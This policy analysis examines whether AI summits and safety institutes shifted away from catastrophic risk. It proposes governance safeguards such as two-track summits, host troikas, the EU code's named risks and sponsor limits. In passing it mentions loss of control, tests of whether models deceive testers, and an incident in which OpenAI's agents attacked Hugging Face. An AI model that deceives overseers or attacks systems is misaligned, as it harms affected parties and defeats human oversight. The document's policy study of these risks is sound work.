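| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an arms race with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and salon dinners |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Funding laboratories and research centres |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding what a model's training data contains |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside the industry as out of date |

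These numbers reflect what experts perceived and don't measure how much any channel changed policy. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of possible channels and asked which mattered, so a channel on the list was more likely to come up. The researchers didn't approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Kevin Wei, who conducted the interviews, was a fellow at RAND, which critics of the safety funders accuse of having too much influence.

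Most of the experts interviewed did not think that anyone had yet captured American AI policy, although many worried about the amount of industry influence. Most feared that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. These answers count somewhat against the suspicion, which the French AI commission shared, that talk of catastrophe is mainly a way for large American firms to protect their market.

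The experts' emphasis on agenda-setting fits Bachrach and Baratz's account of power, since a company that has convinced officials that safety and innovation conflict won't have to oppose many bills. One former congressional staffer said companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying others to change their minds, much as foundations favoured the more moderate civil rights groups.

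### New names for the safety institutes

Shortly after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Later in 2025, the United States replaced its AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Seth and Sankarapu count both changes as signs of a retreat from work on catastrophic risk, but the British case shows that a new name is weak evidence of such a retreat.

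The British institute's original mandate was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In explaining the new name, the government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. Loss of control is not on that list, which may mean it lost some priority. But MacCarthy thinks the new name merely described what the institute was already doing. In late 2024, for instance, it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

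The institute's money and work changed less than its name. Its planned budget falls only modestly, and Seth and Sankarapu themselves list it among the testing bodies that had expanded their access to unreleased models by 2026. So the renaming probably was not a retreat from catastrophic risk as a whole (about 80 per cent confidence). It is much less certain whether work on loss of control kept its share. Knowing how many staff work on each subject would help to settle that question.

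The institute's dependence on companies is a better reason for concern than its new name, which no company is known to have asked for. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who praised the institute's speed and said "we give them [access] to our model". Because that access is voluntary, a developer that disliked the results could refuse next time, and staff might soften a report without being asked. Regularly publishing findings that embarrass the companies would be one sign that this isn't happening.

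The American change went further, replacing one institute with another whose name includes innovation and omits safety. But the Trump administration made the change openly and is accountable to voters for it. Carpenter and Moss think capture is less likely when elected politicians weaken a policy in public than when an agency does so quietly. Unless a comparison of the institute's budget, staff and tests before and after 2025 suggests otherwise, the renaming looks more like an open political decision than capture, though it could still be a bad decision.

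### Verdicts on four cases

The percentages in the table are rough judgements, and one document could move some of them a long way.

| Case | Verdict | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit | Capture by the host | Moderate, about 65% | Records showing that most governments wanted to drop frontier risk |
| New Delhi summit | Adding access and jobs was legitimate | Fairly high, about 80% | Evidence that newcomers signed under pressure |
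| New Delhi summit | Leaving out frontier risk entirely was capture by the host | Low, about 50% | A draft clause on frontier risk, and a record of who removed it |
| Development goals | Legitimate reprioritization | High, about 90% | Evidence that a powerful government or donor bought support for particular goals |
| NAACP | Capture by the funder | Low, about 60% | A plan from before the grant talks in which its leaders put schools first |

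The answers to most of these questions suggest capture at the Paris summit. Ministers in Seoul had left work for the Paris summit to do, the evidence of risk was growing, and France, the host, had an industry to promote. Governments could refuse to sign, but those in the EU had only two days to consider the final text. The main reason to doubt that it was capture is that dozens of governments signed, and some may have agreed with France.

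The New Delhi summit's addition of one subject and omission of another have to be judged separately. Adding access to AI looks like a legitimate change of priorities, because many governments wanted to discuss it and India gave its reasons openly. No comparable demand explains why the declaration left out even a single sentence about frontier risk, which 26 of the endorsing countries had recognized at Bletchley. But those 26 may have stopped caring about it, the others may never have cared, and without the drafts we can't tell whether anyone tried to include it.

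The development goals pass the test of legitimacy most easily, because the negotiators worked from a public mandate, small countries spoke, and those whose positions lost could object until the final morning. The resulting list was too long to guide anyone's budget, but its length doesn't show that the procedure was unfair.

The letters between White and Ernst give the NAACP case better direct evidence of a funder's power than any other case here. The verdict is still less certain than the one on Paris, because the NAACP's leaders may already have come to believe that lynching was in decline and schools were a better target. The success of the schools campaign, which ended in *Brown v. Board of Education*, doesn't make capture less likely, since a funder can force a good decision on its partners.

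## Rules that keep catastrophic risk on a broad agenda

No rule required a host to finish earlier work, so France was free to leave the risk thresholds planned in Seoul out of the Paris statement. A coalition can adopt such rules before it widens, while its members still agree on its purpose. It will probably need several, because a rule that prevents one kind of loss may not prevent another. If the valley committee reserves an hour of every meeting for the dam, it can't spend that hour on the school buses or the phone mast, but the haulage firm's manager can still hint that he would prefer the committee to do little with it.

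### A separate track for advanced AI

Shortly before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed dividing each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with the governance of advanced AI, and a core group of countries would set its agenda. Track 2 would cover the public benefits of AI, with a longer guest list and an agenda chosen by the host. Governments would concentrate their political declarations on Track 1. A host could then add farming or culture to the programme without taking time from frontier risk.

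The proposal is also meant to keep each host from starting over. Core members would choose hosts two years ahead, and the previous, current and next hosts would plan together as a "troika". A committee of core members would maintain a multi-year roadmap. A small permanent staff would keep track of what governments had promised, and ministers and experts would meet between summits to check progress.

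Velasco and colleagues considered other designs and explained what was wrong with them. The table gives the main ones they decided against.

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss only advanced AI | Concentrated progress on critical risks | Seems to dwell on dangers and ignore opportunities |
| Let the host choose all the guests | Quick, and suited to the host's agenda | Attendance varies from year to year, and the choice can look like favouritism |
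| Invite every country | The most legitimacy | Slow decisions, weak results and too broad an agenda |
| Let the host set the whole agenda | One government clearly owns the result | Unfinished work may lapse |
| Run many parallel workstreams | Room for specialists and varied opinions | Groups work in isolation and need a lot of coordination |
| Create an independent secretariat | The best continuity | Expensive, slow to negotiate, and some governments may distrust the organization that houses it |

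The last drawback is practical, because China isn't a member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that would be an obvious home for a secretariat. The memo also warns that too many rules could make leaders lose interest, since some of them invest in a summit because they can shape it.

Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, is one of the memo's 30 authors, and two others were at Google DeepMind. Leading AI companies would join Track 1 as members or observers, so DeepMind would presumably gain a place. According to the memo, its authors don't all agree with every recommendation.

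The strongest objection is that a core group shuts out most of the world. The memo's tentative list for Track 1 has 15 countries and the EU. All 15 countries took part in the Bletchley summit, but 13 others that took part are not on the list, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Velasco and colleagues concede that a curated membership could look elitist, but reply that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with broader AI issues. That is a poor answer for a government worried about losing control of advanced AI, because it would still be excluded from the discussion of that subject.

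The list also conflicts with the plan to rotate hosting between regions, because only Track 1 countries could bid and none of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America. Switzerland isn't on the list either, so it couldn't have offered to host in 2027. The memo does say that members should review the entry criteria periodically. These include expertise and regulation as well as the ability to build frontier models, and a looser reading of them would let in Kenya, which already belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes.

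Bletchley and Seoul both had something like a core group, a smaller set of governments that met separately from the ministers. The results were mixed, since the small leaders' session in Seoul produced the text that left out catastrophe. A core group therefore needs an assigned subject as well as a small membership, and the proposal does assign a subject. Its larger gap is that hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables". Even if a core committee had put risk thresholds on the Paris agenda, France could still have published a statement without them.

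### When three hosts decide together

Joint planning makes an agenda steadier but doesn't necessarily favour the founding priority. Suppose each host has the same chance of wanting to drop catastrophic risk and decides independently. The table shows how likely the subject is to disappear from a given summit under three rules.

| Chance that any one host wants to drop it | Current host decides | Two of three hosts decide | All three must agree to drop it |
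|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 34% |

Majority rule makes catastrophic risk more likely to stay on the agenda if most hosts care about it, and less likely if most don't. It also makes reversals rarer. If each host is as likely to care as not, a single host's decision differs from the previous host's half the time, but a troika's majority changes only a quarter of the time, because two of its three members stay on. This protects a priority already on the agenda but makes it harder to restore one that has just been dropped.

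A troika for Paris would have consisted of South Korea, France and India. France and India already co-chaired the governance group, and India's declaration later omitted frontier risk, so a majority of the troika might well have approved the Paris statement. If all three had needed to agree before unfinished work was dropped, South Korea could have insisted on keeping the thresholds it had helped to negotiate.

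Real hosts aren't independent. Governments volunteer to host partly because they like what the summits have become, so three like-minded hosts in a row are more likely than the table shows.

### What Geneva has adopted

The Swiss have adopted some of this design without creating a core track. The United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, had about two years' notice. The Swiss Federal Council worked with India on its bid, and Digital Watch reports that President Parmelin also looked forward to working with the Emirates. The three countries amount to an informal troika, though nobody has announced a shared roadmap or said what happens if they disagree.

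Geneva will also follow the advice to coordinate with the United Nations. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, the summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual conference organized by the UN's telecommunications agency. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, said Switzerland wanted stable and effective processes for international dialogue. But AI for Good mainly showcases useful applications in fields such as health care and farming. Holding the events together will bring in more people, but without a separate track for frontier risk, many will come for other topics.

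Swiss members of parliament who wanted the summit to focus on extreme risks have tried a different safeguard by putting their demand into motions. In November the government said it was willing to accept them. According to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, the motions would instruct the government to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. The government would also support an international network for shared safety standards and independent evaluation and verification. The National Council still has to vote, and the upper house would have to agree before the motions became a formal instruction.

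This could limit a host's freedom more effectively than an agreement among summit governments, because parliament can question Rösti about the result and refuse him money. But the motion only requires the government to work towards standards, not to obtain them, and it doesn't bind foreign governments. The government gave no reasons for accepting it, so it is hard to tell whether its priorities have changed or it just wanted to avoid losing a vote. On 13 November it had opposed a separate motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

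Gerhard Andrey, the Green member behind one of the accepted motions, thinks the government has become interested in the subject after initial hesitation. In Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*, he proposes that Switzerland's national cybersecurity test institute become an independent laboratory for AI, since manufacturers still largely test their own models. He would also like rules for the most dangerous systems to be negotiated in Geneva, as rules for the largest banks are in Basel. Andrey has reason to present his own motion as a success, but he suggests outcomes that people could check after the summit.

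### A closed list of named risks

A separate track reserves time for a subject, but participants can still define the subject so broadly that nobody has to discuss the worst cases. The EU has tried to prevent this by naming those cases.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. It specifies four risks that signatories must always assess:

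| Risk | What the company must consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

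For each risk, the company works out how the harm could happen, tests the model and compares the result with criteria it has set in advance. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it must report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. A company therefore can't treat loss of control as something its ordinary cybersecurity team already covers. Velasco and colleagues count the code among the initiatives that built on the companies' earlier summit commitments, so some of the work from Seoul continued in European law after the summits turned to other subjects.

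Independent experts drafted the code over about eight months, with comments from hundreds of companies, campaigners and researchers. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: versions of the final four, plus large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that companies only had to consider. Automated research no longer had its own heading, and the final text mentions it under loss of control.

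Digital rights groups and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected to the third draft. They had a good argument, because the Act defines systemic risk to include serious harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A list that makes four risks compulsory and leaves the others optional gives companies a reason to spend their testing budgets on those four. Catastrophic risk gained its place partly by displacing concerns that campaigners had worked to get into the law.

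The drafters addressed some of this complaint in the final version. Companies must first look for any systemic risk their model might pose, including risks to fundamental rights. They must then assess the four named risks, which include biological weapons, whatever that search finds. The international rules on reporting disease outbreaks combine a broad test and a short list in much the same way. But companies still don't have to assess a risk to fundamental rights unless their own search identifies it.

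By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the leading Chinese developers weren't among the first signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act if it sells its models in Europe, but it has to find another way to show the AI Office that it complies.

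Companies can technically comply with such a list by setting lenient criteria, since each decides what is acceptable. The list can also become outdated, as the old list of reportable diseases did, because the next serious danger from AI may not be one of the four. There is no good measure yet of whether the code has changed what developers do. The largest developers were already testing for biological and cyber misuse before they signed, so the list may have mostly described what they already did.

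A text without a list has different problems. In *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider), a Swiss ambassador recommends the Vilnius Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He led the negotiations among 55 countries and calls the convention's principles simple and clear. They commit governments to protecting human dignity and autonomy. General principles probably made agreement easier, and a loss of control over AI would certainly violate human autonomy. But a government could comply with a principle like that for years without testing any models.

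### Scientists and institutes outside the host's control

A summit host that leaves a subject off the programme can't easily stop others from working on it. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full report before Paris and the second before New Delhi. When Velasco and colleagues wrote, 75 international experts oversaw the project, with support from 30 countries, the UN and the EU.

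The report makes it harder for a summit host to say that there is no evidence of catastrophic risk. Its writers decide what goes in, and the host cannot edit it. Encouragingly, it has outlasted three changes of host and the removal of "safety" from the summits' names. In late 2025 the writers also began to issue shorter updates, because a yearly report was falling behind the technology.

Although the report was independent, the organizers in Paris put it in a side event. A summit could prevent this with a standing rule requiring governments to discuss the findings and respond in writing before they negotiate a declaration. The interim meetings that Velasco and colleagues propose would partly achieve this, because ministers and experts would use the latest scientific report to prepare for the main summit. The report also depends on the support of one government, because Britain's AI Security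 Institute provides its secretariat.

The international network of AI safety institutes does more technical work. According to Velasco and colleagues, it began with nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States) and the EU's AI Office. Members have tested models together, including AI agents working in several languages, partly to see whether different laboratories get the same results. Before the Paris summit, Velasco had suggested that summits could help the institutes agree on shared research plans, data exchange and, eventually, a common framework for responding quickly to new dangers.

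In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As with the renamed national institutes, the new name does not necessarily mean that the work has changed. The network can still measure whether a model deceives its testers. But "measurement" is so broad that a member could drop tests for loss of control and still fit the name. A published list of what the network tests each year would show whether that happens.

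The network also leaves out China. Velasco and colleagues warn that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China and other non-members might feel excluded and participate less. Technical bodies can continue when political attention moves elsewhere, but to work on frontier risk they need access to the models, and this network does not include one of the two leading AI powers.

### The United Nations as a second home

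The UN has far more members than any AI summit, which is normally a reason to expect a crowded agenda. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The following February it appointed the panel's 40 members, though the United States voted against. The panel summarizes evidence each year without telling governments what to do, and governments discuss its work at the Dialogue. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military uses of AI.

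The main advantage of the panel and the Dialogue is that no summit host controls them. France and India could set the agenda at their own summits, but neither could abolish the panel. The two bodies also address the complaint about exclusion. The first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, attracted over 170 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

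Catastrophic risk was still on the agenda of this broad gathering, at least at the start. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a report from the UN's news service, described the central question as whether AI can benefit everyone safely, fairly and without "catastrophic harm". The Dialogue opened on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, so that incident can't explain the wording. But a news service chose those words. A negotiated text signed by 170 governments would be much better evidence, though the need for consensus would also make dilution much more likely.

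In November the UN planned something closer to a two-track summit. Secretary-General Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, invited about 150 people to a special meeting on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, published shortly before the meeting, participants would first discuss a proposed framework for managing AI risks, which countries could use to build their own safety institutions. A second roundtable would cover access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

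The Bridgetown meeting held a separate session on newcomers' concerns, so they did not take time away from safety. It also discussed computer security, which connected the two. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. A government with no such team needs both access to expertise and protection from frontier systems built elsewhere.

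However, the organizers planned only pledges and calls to action, not a negotiated outcome. This avoids bargaining in which 30 governments each remove a clause, but it creates no obligations. The proposed framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Gill cited growing support for two other voluntary texts: 32 states and the European Commission now back the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, and 17 states and ten developers back Macron's. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal had started with 22 leaders two months earlier, so a text can gain broad support and keep its focus on frontier risk when governments join after its subject is fixed. This may be harder when the same governments write the text together.

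### Ring-fenced money and limits on sponsors

Ring-fencing can protect a priority's budget, but how well it does so depends on whether the coalition reserves a share of its income or a fixed amount. Suppose a coalition has an income of 400 units and reserves 20 per cent, or 80, for catastrophic risk. If a large donor leaves and income falls to 200, a reserved share provides 40 units, while a fixed amount still provides 80. If income instead doubles to 800, the share provides 160 and the fixed amount 80. A coalition worried about both cases could promise whichever is larger.

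Treasurers can get around either rule. Suppose members were also spending 30 units of general money on catastrophic risk. Once the reserve exists, the treasurer can say that the subject has its own budget and move the 30 to something else. Total spending then falls from 110 to 80, even though the reserve is intact. Members should therefore ask for the coalition's total yearly spending on catastrophic risk, and check who decides what counts toward that total.

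American emergency planning offers some evidence that separate budgets work, because programmes for vaccines and drugs against particular threats kept their own budgets within an all-hazards system. But those programmes had strong supporters in Congress, which may explain both why their budgets were kept separate and why they were funded. A separate budget probably won't last long if nobody in power cares about its subject.

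Summit organizers can reserve meeting time in the same way, for example by guaranteeing catastrophic risk an hour in the main session. Ministers' attention is harder to reserve, since they can send a deputy for that hour.

Sponsors raise a separate problem. In June 2025, the Swiss Federal Council said it expected to fund its summit from the existing budget, outside contributions and sponsorship. According to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*, the government will ask the private sector to contribute and will omit a leaders' meeting to limit costs. The small budget has therefore already affected who will attend, regardless of what sponsors want.

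Switzerland has set a rule for sponsors of its 2027 AI summit. Financial contributions give no influence over the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* says that sponsors may not exert "undue influence". The German version is the better rule, because "undue" lets people argue about how much influence is acceptable.

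Even that version mainly prevents an open sale. It can't stop an official from guessing what a sponsor would like, as Walter White did with the Garland Fund, and the brief rule as announced has no cap on contributions or outside check. A cap would make it easier for officials to displease any one company, but ten AI developers with the same view of regulation would still be a problem.

Switzerland could add to its rule by collecting the money before it settles the agenda, publishing each contribution and refusing refunds. Officials would then have less reason to fear offending a sponsor, although they might still want its help next time. There is no record yet of how the Swiss rule works, and the most useful test will be how officials handle a proposal that a large sponsor dislikes.

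### Amendment, veto and leaving

Members can limit a drafter's advantage by insisting on the right to amend the text and enough time to do so. This would have helped the EU governments that had two days to approve the Paris statement. A coalition might require a week between the last draft and the decision, and ask the drafter to publish rejected amendments with reasons. Adam's Law, which legislators could amend, is weak evidence for this approach.

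Amendments can remove a founding priority as easily as restore one, so founders who fear this may want a veto over its removal. In the three-host table, if each host has a 70 per cent chance of wanting to drop the subject, requiring all three to agree cuts the chance of losing it from 70 per cent to 34 per cent. But a veto also protects mistaken priorities. If the engineer finds the dam sound, the village below it could still make the committee discuss it for eight hours a year. Newcomers will also reasonably ask why the founders' concern has a protection that theirs doesn't.

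A delay is easier to defend. If any member demanded it, the coalition would have to announce a proposal to drop or demote its founding priority, publish the evidence for the change and wait until the next meeting to decide. A majority could still make the change, but the priority couldn't disappear in a draft that arrives two days before the deadline. The procedure would also leave the kind of record that investigators lack for New Delhi.

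The last protection is to leave the coalition. Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI without much difficulty because it had little to lose. A group that wants the same freedom needs some financial reserves, its own staff and the right to publish under its own name. It should also decide in advance what would make it leave, such as two summits in a row that set aside no time for frontier risk, because otherwise each small loss will look like a poor reason to resign.

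The break-even share for staying depends on what the group could achieve after leaving, which may be less than it achieved before joining. If a group that once produced 100 units of results would now produce 70 on its own, it should stay in a coalition with 400 equally effective units as long as more than 17.5 per cent of them go to catastrophic risk.

A member's threat to leave changes a coalition's agenda only if the other members want it to stay, and in Paris France went ahead without American and British signatures. Leaving can also weaken support for work on catastrophic risk within the coalition, because the members who leave are usually the ones who would have defended it. A founding member might do better to withdraw from a weak joint text but continue the technical work, as governments can when they decline to sign a declaration but keep their institute in the international network.

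### Matching rules to failures

In the table, "evidence" means someone has used a similar safeguard with visible results, and "argument" means the case for the safeguard rests on reasoning or on a trial that has barely begun.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Basis | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate core track | New subjects take meeting time | Argument, with mixed results from small sessions at Bletchley and Seoul | Excludes most countries, and the host still controls the results |
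| Joint planning by three hosts | One host drops unfinished work | Argument, with a partial trial in Geneva | Three like-minded hosts can entrench a loss |
| Instruction from the host's parliament | The host puts its own interests first | Argument, with Swiss motions pending | Doesn't bind other governments |
| Closed list of risks | A general category absorbs a specific threat | Some evidence from health rules and budgets, but too early for the EU code | Misses new dangers and demotes those left off |
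| International AI Safety Report | A host denies or ignores the evidence | Evidence that it survives changes of host, but not that hosts act on it | Organizers can put it in a side event |
| Network of institutes | Technical work stops when leaders lose interest | Evidence that joint testing continues | Excludes China and depends on access to models |
| UN panel and Dialogue | One host controls the agenda, or most countries have no say | Argument, after one Dialogue | Broad mandate and no power over developers |
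| Ring-fenced money | Partners divert funds to other goals | Some evidence from American emergency planning | General spending falls to compensate |
| Limits on sponsors | Funders steer the agenda | Argument | Staff anticipate what sponsors want |
| Amendment rights | The drafter controls the choices | Argument from voting models, with weak evidence from California | Too little time to use them |
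| Veto or delay before removal | A founding priority disappears unnoticed | Argument | A veto can protect an outdated priority |
| Planned right to leave | Members depend on the coalition | Argument, with one clear example in Access Now | The subject loses its defenders inside |
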